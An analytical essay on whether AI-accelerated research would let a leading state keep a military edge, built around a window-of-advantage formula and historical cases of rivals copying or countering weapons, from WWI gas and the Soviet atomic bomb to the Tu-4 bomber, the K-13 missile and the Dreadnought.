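# Copying and countering breakthrough weapons: does faster science favour the leader?

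## What does it take for a new weapon to give a lasting advantage?

Military innovation is the process by which armed forces adopt new weapons and new ways of using them. A state that fields a new weapon first (the leader, or first mover) gains an advantage over its rivals, who then try to remove it, usually by building the weapon themselves or finding a way to blunt it. Historians and political scientists have long studied this contest through cases such as poison gas, radar and the atomic bomb. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in it because, if AI systems can do a large share of scientific and engineering work, a country with the best of them might complete years of weapons research in months and field weapons that no rival could match.

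Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive as the 20 to 30 years of technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If AI progresses fast enough, he argues, a lead of months might be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise treats superintelligence more as a way to speed up all military innovation at once than as one more weapon. Writers on the subject use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

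In a more cautious version from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. Before the last planned American Columbia-class missile submarine first deployed, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years past the point planners had expected it to reach by the end of that boat's service life. The scenario is hypothetical, and they concede that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on the pace of science.

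A new weapon's advantage may not last once rivals have seen it. An unseen weapon has not yet won a battle or deterred anyone, but seeing it teaches rivals a good deal. They learn that it is possible, which removes an uncertainty that causes many research programmes to fail. They also learn something of how it works, from its effects or wreckage, and what they need to defend against, which they previously had to guess. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that any technology that gives one side a significant edge becomes the obvious thing for the other side to attack, and he expects first-mover advantages from advanced AI to be "comparatively limited". According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), after drones proved decisive in Ukraine, militaries elsewhere funded both autonomous systems and counter-drone defences.

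Weisiger reasons from the general character of recent wars, and Aschenbrenner from the power of the technology. Neither gives much attention to how long rivals take to respond, although both conclusions depend on it. A one-year lead gives a large advantage if rivals need ten years to respond, but none if they need six months.

### Copying and countering

Rivals can copy a weapon or counter it. A countermeasure is a device, tactic or change of practice that reduces a weapon's effect without copying the weapon. The definition has to cover more than devices. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts decoys, manoeuvring warheads and operational changes, such as striking the defences first, as countermeasures to missile defence.

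The first large gas attack of the First World War prompted both copying and countermeasures. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry the gas into the opposing trenches. The defenders had no protection, and many fled in panic. The Germans took ground that they held for two and a half years.

The countermeasure came first. British headquarters recommended almost at once that soldiers breathe through cotton field dressings dampened with bicarbonate of soda or, failing that, with water or urine. The first of 100,000 French gauze masks were on their way to the front within three days, according to the Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare* (2008). A British gas officer later claimed that his side had protection within three weeks. That is probably too optimistic, since soldiers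 complained of choking in the army's first masks, but in June the British issued 2.5 million hoods that were much better. A fair estimate of the delay is therefore three to ten weeks.

Britain took five months to copy Germany's chlorine attack, and copied it poorly. In late September 1915 the British released the gas at Loos, in northern France. According to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopaedia of the war, they used the method of Fritz Haber, the chemist who had directed the German attack. The wind was nearly calm, connections on the cylinders leaked and the crews had too little training, so the gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers in the first three days.

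Countering was quicker here because it was a smaller job. To copy the attack, the British needed tons of chlorine, thousands of steel cylinders, specially formed companies to handle them and some ability to judge the wind. To counter it, they only had to keep one substance out of soldiers' lungs. Most weapons work only when several conditions are met, so a countermeasure can succeed by preventing any one of them. For example, the magnetic mines of the Second World War exploded when they detected the magnetic field of a steel ship. Navies responded by running a cable around the hull and passing a current through it to cancel the field. To do this, they had to know what set off a mine, but not how to manufacture one.

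The leader also tends to reveal part of the countermeasure. German troops had to advance through the remains of their own gas, so they carried respirators, and the Allies captured some. The French used these to identify the gas as chlorine and work out what would neutralise it. Any weapon that endangers its user has this problem, because the user must bring the countermeasure to the battlefield, where the enemy can capture it.

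The usual way to judge whether a countermeasure is cheaper is to compare its price with that of the weapon it stops, but CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* rejects that comparison as too simple. Naval officers defending ships in the Red Sea would have used the cheapest interceptor that worked, but the cheap options were often ineffective or put the ship at needless risk. Sometimes no adequate countermeasure is available. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and gas masks were not enough because it burned the skin through clothing. No army found a satisfactory defence against it before the war ended.

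### The window of advantage

Four lengths of time make the dispute more exact. The first three start when the rival learns of the weapon.

- **Copying lag** is the time until the rival fields a comparable weapon in useful numbers.
- **Countermeasure lag** is the time until the rival fields an effective countermeasure.
- **Fielding time** is the time until the leader has enough of the weapon to decide a conflict.
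- **Window of advantage** (W) is the period in which the leader has enough of the weapon and the rival has neither a copy nor a countermeasure.

The rival needs only one of its two responses to work, so the shorter lag is the one that matters:

W = min(copying lag, countermeasure lag) − fielding time

Suppose that a rival would need 48 months to copy a weapon and 12 months to counter it, and that the leader needs 18 months to build a decisive stock. Then W = 12 − 18 = −6 months. The countermeasure arrives half a year before the leader is ready, and there is no window at all. Now suppose that the leader does most of its building in secret, so that when the rival finds out only three more months of production remain. Then W = 12 − 3 = 9 months. (These numbers are illustrative and describe no real weapon.)

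The weapon and the rival were the same in both cases, so the 15-month difference came entirely from when the rival found out. If the leader guards its blueprints so well that the copying lag doubles to 96 months, W in the first case is still −6, because the rival's countermeasure closes the window first. Protecting designs from theft lengthens the window only where countering is slower than copying. If the rival could find no countermeasure, the original copying lag of 48 months would set the limit, and W would be 30 months even without secrecy. Much of the disagreement about AI and military dominance is about which of these situations the next weapon will resemble. Faster research does not settle it, since it could shorten the rival's lags as well as the leader's fielding time.

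How long it takes to copy or counter a weapon depends as much on the rival as on the weapon. Russia first faced a large German chlorine attack at the end of May 1915, and it took more than a year to retaliate in kind. Its troops kept suffering heavy losses because a weak industry and a corrupt bureaucracy were slow to supply good masks. Britain and France responded to the same gas much faster. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* raises a similar concern that states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly.

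How long a weapon takes to copy also depends on what it is made of. Kyle Dotterrer, a captain at the US Army Cyber Institute, points out in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that students have been able to read how fission works for most of a century, yet no more than nine countries have ever built a bomb. Enriched uranium and precision equipment are hard to get, and states can deny them to one another. Knowing that a weapon is possible, or even how it works, shortens the copying lag only as far as access to materials allows.

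Enthusiasts for rapid research most easily overlook the time it takes to turn a design into a stockpile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt, at least in the short term, that AI will let a country manufacture them fast enough to dominate. This argument is weaker if AI does speed up factories, as Aschenbrenner expects. Weisiger adds that firepower destroys equipment quickly when opponents are equal, so a leader must keep replacing what it loses. A lasting advantage therefore requires both an initial stock and a sufficient rate of production.

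Secrecy is the easiest way to shorten the time between the enemy's discovery of a weapon and its large-scale use. Germany held back mustard gas until it had a vast stock, then fired about 2,500 tons in over a million shells within ten days. In the first three weeks of this shelling, the British suffered more casualties than in all earlier gas attacks combined. They did not fire mustard gas of their own manufacture until September 1918, about 14 months after the first attack. Germany had revealed chlorine, by contrast, before it was ready to profit from it. General Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army, had regarded the Ypres attack mainly as a diversion, and he later admitted that the reserves needed to exploit it were not in place. Further gas attacks in late April and May failed to break the line.

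Secrecy has limits, though, because a rival can make the same discovery independently. Pruet and colleagues cite public key cryptography, a method of encoding messages, which British intelligence discovered and kept secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. They worry that capable AI could expose technical secrets in this way without any theft. A rival may also get a warning, but a warning helps only those who believe it. The British had known of German preparations at Ypres for several days but assumed that the attempt would fail. In the formula, a rival counts as having learned of a weapon when it takes the weapon seriously enough to start work on a response.

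### What the formula leaves out

Gas remained useful after soldiers had masks, whereas W is defined as if a countermeasure made a weapon useless from a particular date. By the end of 1915 every British soldier in France had a mask of some kind, yet gas shells grew from a negligible share of artillery ammunition in that year to about half of German and a quarter of British ammunition by the Armistice of November 1918. Gunners kept using gas because it caught men who were slow to put on their masks and forced everyone else to fight in one. A German commander at Arras in 1917 reported that his respirators gave complete protection, but that wearing them for hours tired his men out, and that the gas hit the horses badly enough to disrupt his ammunition supply.

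A countered weapon can still burden the rival, in part because the countermeasure itself takes money and effort. Armies had to manufacture gas masks by the million, train soldiers to use them, and replace them as new gases appeared. A leader might reasonably build a weapon for which W is negative if countering it takes more of the rival's money, factory time or fighting efficiency than building it takes of the leader's. That would be an advantage of a kind, though far short of the dominance described in the strong claim.

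If a defence stops half of a weapon's effect, the leader may need about twice as many weapons, which lengthens its fielding time rather than closing the window outright. The leader can also change the weapon, and the calculation then starts again. Germany followed chlorine with phosgene, a deadlier gas, in December 1915, but the British had anticipated it and already issued a helmet treated against it, so the countermeasure lag was effectively zero. Germany then did much better with mustard gas. A calculation of W covers one such exchange, and the leader's overall position depends on how many exchanges it wins and how quickly it can start the next.

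Fielding time also rests on a different sort of assumption, that some quantity of the weapon would decide a conflict. Germany used mustard gas for 14 months before the British could reply in kind. It had a large stock ready on the first day, and there was no adequate protection against the burns. By the lags alone, Germany had a window of more than a year. It still lost the war, because the gas injured and exhausted troops but did not break a defended front, and probably would not have done so in any amount that German industry could have produced. The fielding time for such a weapon is effectively infinite, so the leader has no window in which to win, however long the rival takes to respond.

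## How have rivals copied weapons they saw, captured or stole?

How long a rival takes to copy a weapon depends heavily on what it starts with. Working from a stolen design is a different job from working from a captured machine, and a rival that has only detected a distant explosion has more to do than in either case. Between 1944 and 1960 the Soviet Union started from all three as it matched the American atomic bomb, the B-29 bomber, the Sidewinder missile and the hydrogen bomb. Russia opened part of the Soviet archives after the Cold War, so historians can check what the copiers knew and when, which is unusual for secret weapons programmes.

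### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test in July 1945. It was a copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had described in detail to Soviet intelligence. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, told him they used the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

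Soviet physicists could make good use of stolen information because they already knew the subject. By 1941 Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of material rather than tons, starting from a paper that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain the year before. Spies then supplied what the Soviet scientists could not find out for themselves. For example, Fuchs reported properties of plutonium that they could not measure because they had no plutonium. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly.

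It is uncertain how much time spying saved the Soviet programme. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, give the usual estimate that Fuchs saved it one year, or perhaps two. That figure covers only one spy. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), two historians had just identified another, named Seborer, and were still waiting for government files on what his work had been. Soviet secrecy also reduced the saving. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, could not tell his colleagues that he was reading American secrets. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on Holloway's research, describes how he presented ideas in seminars as if they were his own, and the physicists then did the research independently.

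Having a design saves time only if the lack of one is holding up the programme, and the Soviet bomb programme was held up mostly by a lack of uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its ore would come from. It had some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and access to one small source in Czechoslovakia. That December General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, and Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 large deposits turned up in the Erzgebirge mountains, inside the Soviet zone of Germany.

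After Hiroshima, the Soviet bomb project grew from perhaps a thousand people early in 1945 to more than 600,000 by 1951. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, and another 200,000 or more worked in construction. Even so, engineers had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment works produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If the enriched uranium had been ready before the plutonium, the Soviet Union would have tested a uranium bomb instead, so the supply of material determined which American bomb it copied. Kurchatov's first target date for a bomb had been 1947.

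A rough comparison suggests that an atomic bomb design is worth little without the industrial plant to build it. The United States tested a bomb 45 months after President Roosevelt approved its programme in October 1941. The Soviet Union, which had a proven design, took 48 months from Stalin's order for a crash programme in August 1945. This comparison understates the value of the espionage, because the Soviet Union had just lost some 26 million people and much of its industry in the war. Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of Holloway's book, calls the achievement a "remarkable feat" for that reason. But most of the 48 months went on work that spies could not have done.

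### Knowing that it could be done

The Soviet government had good information about the bomb for nearly four years before it acted urgently. A secret British report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow that October, but the government did nothing with it for about a year. German armies were advancing on the city, and a weapon that was years away could not help. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap because the information from his British agents seemed too good. Stalin set up a small research project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, two months before the first American test, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more staff for the main laboratory.

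On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the Soviet state's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Soviet scientists knew roughly the same physics in late August as they had in July, but the destruction of a city had shown Stalin and Beria that the bomb worked, so they no longer had to trust a spy or a physicist. Hiroshima also frightened them, and the two effects cannot be separated, because a government that learns that a weapon works usually learns at the same moment that its rival has it.

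Germany's physicists, by contrast, never saw the British report, and the country's bomb project stayed at about a thousand people. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg requested so little money that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. Interned in England in 1945, Heisenberg at first refused to believe the radio news of Hiroshima. Historians still disagree about whether he had misjudged the amount of material a bomb required or had not much wanted to work it out. Either way, Germany was a capable rival that did not know a bomb could be built, and it never seriously tried to build one.

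Copying time is best measured from when a rival starts taking a weapon seriously. For the Soviet bomb, the sensible starting date is therefore August 1945, four years before the first test. Counting from the arrival of the British report would nearly double the lag.

### Why American forecasts were late

American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build an atomic bomb than it did. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr) reports that they still gave mid-1953 in a paper produced three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test. British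 intelligence came somewhat closer, with an estimate of January 1951.

The analysts had reasoned from how long the United States had taken to build a bomb. Steury points out that this left out the help the Soviet Union had from espionage, German scientists and American publications such as the Smyth Report, the United States government's official 1945 account of the Manhattan Project. It also left out what he calls the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb would work. He does not quantify any of these or say what Soviet scientists took from the Smyth Report. The CIA did not believe that the Soviet Union had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project, and held this view until at least 1950.

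The analysts' larger mistake was to underestimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could get, though they were right that uranium set the pace. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign sources of rich ore and restricted exports of equipment, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own. The analysts trusted these surveys over a report from a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The engineer reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside the nuclear industry, and the quantity was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

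Denying materials to the Soviet Union slowed its atomic programme. The declassified *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reports that by 1948 American intelligence had learned that the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. But nobody had looked very hard for uranium before 1945, and once the Soviet government did, it found enough in the Urals and Eastern Europe. Denial works best with materials that a determined rival cannot find or make elsewhere, and in 1945 nobody knew whether uranium was one of them.

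### What the monopoly was worth

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Whether this was a window of advantage in the strict sense depends on how long the United States took to field them. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation about a later study at Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, that used official American figures. It concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union in 1953, with about 1,000 fission bombs, but could have turned the country into a radioactive desert by 1957, with perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs.

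If that is right, the fielding time was eight to twelve years from August 1945. The copying lag was four years to the first Soviet test and about six to October 1951, when a Soviet aircraft first dropped an atomic bomb. Subtracting the fielding time from the six-year lag gives a W of −2 to −6 years, so the monopoly ended before it could have been decisive. I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, because a Russian weapons laboratory is not a neutral judge of whether Russia would have survived.

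Stalin did not give way to the American bomb, although a government might yield to far fewer bombs than it would take to defeat it. He set out to show that the bomb could not intimidate him, and he told a journalist in 1946 that it was meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He did not expect an American attack, because the United States was demobilising and tired of war, and he blockaded Berlin in 1948, when the United States was still the only country with the bomb. The end of that monopoly had a larger effect on American policy. Burr describes it as one of the things that prompted NSC 68, the April 1950 government paper that called for a massive increase in military spending.

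### Captured aircraft and missiles

The Soviet Union also copied an aircraft to carry its bomb. On 29 July 1944 an American B-29, the most advanced bomber of the war, made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria. Three more came down in Soviet territory soon afterwards, one of them in a crash. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and kept the aircraft. The United States had ignored its earlier request for 120 B-29s.

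Soviet intelligence already had manuals and photographs of the B-29, but these had not been enough to produce one, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. The designer Andrei Tupolev was working on his own heavy bomber, which was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 instead and gave him two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, kept a second as a reference, flew a third and scavenged parts from the wreck. They measured, weighed and photographed every piece and analysed its materials. The project involved about 105,000 parts, 40,000 drawings, and 900 factories and research institutes, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which reports research by the Smithsonian Institution.

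Much of the work of copying the B-29 was making its parts in Soviet factories. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses and could not switch to American ones, so engineers had to choose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet for each piece. They still kept the aircraft within one percent of its intended weight. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were hard to reproduce, and the analogue computers that aimed the remote-controlled guns needed parts that Soviet industry had never made. The engine was easier because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and already had a suitable engine related to the B-29's, although it caught fire as the American one did.

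The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order and less than three years after the first landing. By 1950 Soviet regiments had more than 270 of them, so the lag from the first landing to useful numbers was about five and a half years, roughly twice the lag to the first flight. Soviet factories eventually built about 850.

The Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1956, was a much smaller weapon and took less time to copy. In 1958 China's MiG-17 fighters could fly faster and higher than Taiwan's fighters, so the United States rushed Sidewinders to Taiwan, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. Taiwan's pilots used them to score the first guided-missile kills in air combat on 24 September. Four days later a Sidewinder lodged in a MiG-17 without exploding. The Soviet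 copy, the K-13, was in service by 1960, according to MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets*, an article on a commercial aviation blog. That would make the lag a little over two years at most.

The often-repeated story of the dud missile may not fully explain how the Soviet Union copied the Sidewinder. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sidewinder* attributes the K-13 to stolen plans and adds that the copy was so faithful that it carried the same part numbers. Engineers could have taken those numbers from either drawings or markings on a captured missile. If the plans came first, the Soviet Union started earlier and the real lag was longer, but neither account gives enough detail to show whether they did. The Soviet Union exported the K-13 to its allies in large numbers, and China later copied it. Meanwhile, American manufacturers kept improving the Sidewinder, so a copy of the 1958 missile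 did not match later versions.

### Did fallout give away the hydrogen bomb?

The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, in a test called Mike, on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same general type in November 1955. It had no American hydrogen bomb to take apart, so it could only have copied from stolen papers or from what it could observe at a distance.

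Hirsch and Mathews argued in 1990 that the stolen papers were useless and that the observation may have been decisive. Fuchs, who left Los Alamos in June 1946, knew about an early design, the "classical Super", which American scientists found in 1950 would not work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam conceived the successful design in early 1951. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret 1952 memorandum that the Americans had reached it through a series of accidents, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken a similar course.

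Mike, however, scattered radioactive debris through the atmosphere, and debris carries traces of what happened inside the explosion. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have found the essential idea in it, and that he would have expected the Soviet Union to need about three years afterwards. He also said that British scientists had told him they got the idea this way, from Soviet debris that the Americans had passed to them. American scientists had learned what type of bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 by studying its fallout. Hirsch and Mathews wrote that the information was available but that nobody knew whether Soviet scientists had used it.

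*The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) disputed the claim that the composition of the fallout would lead a competent scientist to the idea behind the bomb. In *The spark of the Super*, Chadwick (2026) writes that the Soviet Union and Britain both progressed independently, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's recollection of what the British told him.

Holloway's 1996 *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* summarised the findings of German Goncharov, a department head at the main Soviet weapons laboratory who had worked from the Russian Presidential Archive. Goncharov concluded that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the US Mike test and reached their own version of the design in early 1954. On its own, this denial would be weak evidence, because Russian scientists and intelligence veterans were then bitterly disputing who deserved credit for the Soviet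 bombs, and foreign scholars could not enter the archive to check.

Two documents that Holloway described in 2018 are better evidence, because officials wrote them in secret at the time. After Stalin died in March 1953, the new prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, received a memorandum on Mike. Its writers believed the explosion had involved some thermonuclear reaction but gave no figure for its power. They were unsure what sort of explosion it had been, so they are unlikely to have worked out the design. Shortly before the Soviet test of November 1955, Kurchatov, Khariton and two others wrote to the party leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had come up with the same idea, though they thought so, judging by the power of the American explosions. Kurchatov had hidden stolen secrets from his own scientists, but he had no obvious reason to hide them from the leaders who had approved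 the spying.

The fallout probably did not give away the design, but the American tests may still have helped. By the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris, and the Soviets could tell from a series of American tests that began on 1 March that the United States had a very powerful thermonuclear weapon. Holloway thinks this seems to have triggered the Soviet discovery, although Goncharov's dating leaves open whether the idea came just before or just after the tests. If Holloway is right, the Soviet designers learned that a workable design existed and had to find it themselves, much as their government had learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work.

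Fuchs could pass on only what the Americans knew at the time, including their mistakes, and the stolen information seems to have done some harm. Beginning in 1948, one Soviet group worked from his material on the classical Super. Soviet scientists kept trying to make that approach work until early 1954, more than three years after the Americans had found that it would not. A second group, which had not seen the material, produced its own design for a less powerful kind of hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Goncharov also found that Fuchs had passed on an idea that later became central to the American design. Nobody in the Soviet Union recognised its use, and neither did Teller or Ulam until about March 1951.

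A newspaper report was enough to start the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme in earnest. Soviet physicists had recommended work on the bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria set the recommendation aside. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would build one. Beria asked for draft decrees as soon as he heard, and Stalin signed them within the month. The United States had no working design to copy until Teller and Ulam produced one about a year later.

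### What the copier received and what it still lacked

| American weapon | What the Soviet Union had | What it still had to do | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A proven design from spies, and certainty that it worked | Find uranium; build reactors and plutonium plants | 4 years from Hiroshima to first test |
| B-29 bomber | Three intact aircraft and one wreck | Redraw every part; develop new materials and electronics; equip factories | 23 months from order to first flight; about 5½ years from first landing to more than 270 aircraft |
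| Sidewinder missile | One unexploded missile, and perhaps stolen plans | Reproduce the parts and manufacture them | About 2 years at most, if work began with the captured missile |
| Hydrogen bomb | A failed early design, and evidence of very large explosions | Find a design that worked | 3 years from the first American test to a comparable Soviet one |

None of these routes gave the Soviet Union the ore, factories or skilled workers it needed for the atomic bomb and the Tu-4. If the usual estimate for Fuchs is right, better secrecy at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two at most, since the uranium and the plants had to come first in any case. Keeping the design secret gave the United States more time with the hydrogen bomb, because by then the Soviets were missing the idea. Stalin ordered production of the special materials in 1950, but the designers still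 had no workable idea four years later. Once they had one, they tested a bomb in less than two years.

Engineers could measure the captured machines whenever a drawing was in doubt, which neither reports nor explosions allowed. But measuring them did not reveal the reasons for their design. Stalin forbade changes to the B-29 partly because altering one part would force changes to others, and a team that had not designed the aircraft could not easily predict which. Exact copying avoided that problem but reproduced the faults. It was possible because Soviet industry could, with great effort, learn to make each of the 105,000 parts. Some scholars argue that the most advanced weapons have since become too complex for a rival to copy this way.

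## Has copying advanced weapons become harder?

The Soviet copy of the B-29 is an example of what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness". A country that starts behind can use what the leader has already worked out. It avoids paying for the original research and failed projects, and can spend the savings on improving the design. Some economists still defend the idea. Lin, in *The logic of China's rise*, attributes China's growth partly to its "latecomer's edge".

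Scholars of international relations generally assumed that weapons spread in the same way, and China's armed forces have largely relied on copying. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), they put most of their technical attention and resources into using inventions from elsewhere, which they reverse-engineer, buy, steal or take over from commercial industry. An article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, argues that copying lets China field new hardware faster and in larger quantities than the United States, though it concedes that a latecomer can also fail to leap ahead.

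The first measurement of how much latecomers save by copying came from ordinary commercial products. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. On average, copying a product legally cost about 65 percent as much as creating it and took about 70 percent as long. Fourteen of the products had not yet been copied, so the researchers relied on estimates from the firms that had created them.

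The saving varied widely. For about half the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of the original outlay, and about one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to create. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that in many of these cases the original firm had better know-how from making related products, which rivals could not easily acquire and the firm's patents did not disclose. Patents were a weaker barrier. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 percent, and rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

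### Why a stolen design may not be enough

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich argue that latecomers have lost most of the saving from copying advanced weapons. They ask why any state would pay for military innovation if copying were easy. This challenges the older view less than they suggest, because Mansfield found that firms routinely created products that others could copy for two-thirds of the cost. The firms expected to profit before the copies arrived. Gilli and Gilli's stronger argument is about how weapons have changed.

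By one estimate, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The series is rough, since the B-29 already had about 105,000 parts in 1944, although it was a heavy bomber. Each part has to work both on its own and alongside the others, and engineers call the work of making parts function together systems integration. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could in principle interfere with each other, which is about 125,000 pairs for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but the number of possible conflicts still grows much faster than the number of parts.

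Software adds to the work of copying a weapon. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 had 5.6 million. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) gives 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a fairly low error rate. At that rate, the F-22's code would start with about 10,000 defects, and engineers would have to find the dangerous ones by testing.

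A follower also needs laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects to use what it has learned. Economists call this absorptive capacity. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any that Soviet industry had. A century ago this was a smaller obstacle, because weapons factories used much the same tools and skills as other factories. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, delivered a reliable, high-performing aircraft engine within a year of starting to produce them. Today, making military aircraft engines requires machine tools more precise than any commercial company uses, and a shipyard worker needs six to eight years to reach 90 percent of full productivity.

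Finally, much of what engineers know about a modern weapon is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that they gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The United States had this problem when it tried to remake Fogbank, a material it had produced in the 1980s for nuclear warheads. Few records of the process survived, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Remaking the material took ten years and more than $90 million. Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors argue that spies can hardly steal knowledge that cannot be written down.

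This knowledge is also spread over many more people than it used to be. Klaus Fuchs could describe the plutonium bomb in detail by himself, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and a defector could bring only a fraction of what they knew. Even the best designers could misjudge a whole aircraft. Kelly Johnson, who led the design of the SR-71 spy plane, believed the shape of the first stealth fighter, the F-117, was too inefficient to fly. He would have been right without the flight-control software, which corrected the aircraft's attitude microsecond by microsecond and took dozens of people more than twenty years to develop.

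Crews have tacit knowledge too. Acquisition Talk's *The Chinese Navy, system of systems, and intangible knowledge* (2019) quotes someone who had taught aboard the American aircraft carrier USS Nimitz and heard the crew talk about their "tribal knowledge" of flying aircraft from a deck. China had shown by then that it could build good carrier hulls, but the hull was the easier part. If the copying lag lasts until the follower has a comparable capability, it includes the years crews spend learning to use the copy.

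Gilli and Gilli judged in 2019 that artificial intelligence could complement designers' creativity and intuition but not replace them. Of their claims, this is the most likely to be overturned by later progress in AI. But AI designers as good as the best human ones would still have to learn how a coating wears or why an engine fails, and much of that learning comes from building and testing.

### The Dreadnought and the F-22

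Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two rising powers that each tried to match a rival's best weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a turbine-driven battleship armed only with big guns. It had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made all of them obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for only a little over ten years. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its navy, had obstructed research on turbines because he feared that more capable ships would cost too much and break up the political coalition that paid for the fleet.

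Germany caught up with Britain anyway. By 1910–11 even German firms without foreign partners were making turbines as good as British ones, and in some cases better. Six-inch armour from the steel company Krupp gave about the same protection as eight-inch British plate. When the German navy tested its new rangefinder against the best British model, the two performed similarly. At the battle of Jutland in 1916 the British hit with 2.45 percent of their shots and the Germans with 2.3 percent, although hit rates depend on training and tactics as well as equipment. Germany succeeded largely because its steel and chemical industries already had much of the knowledge needed to build battleships.

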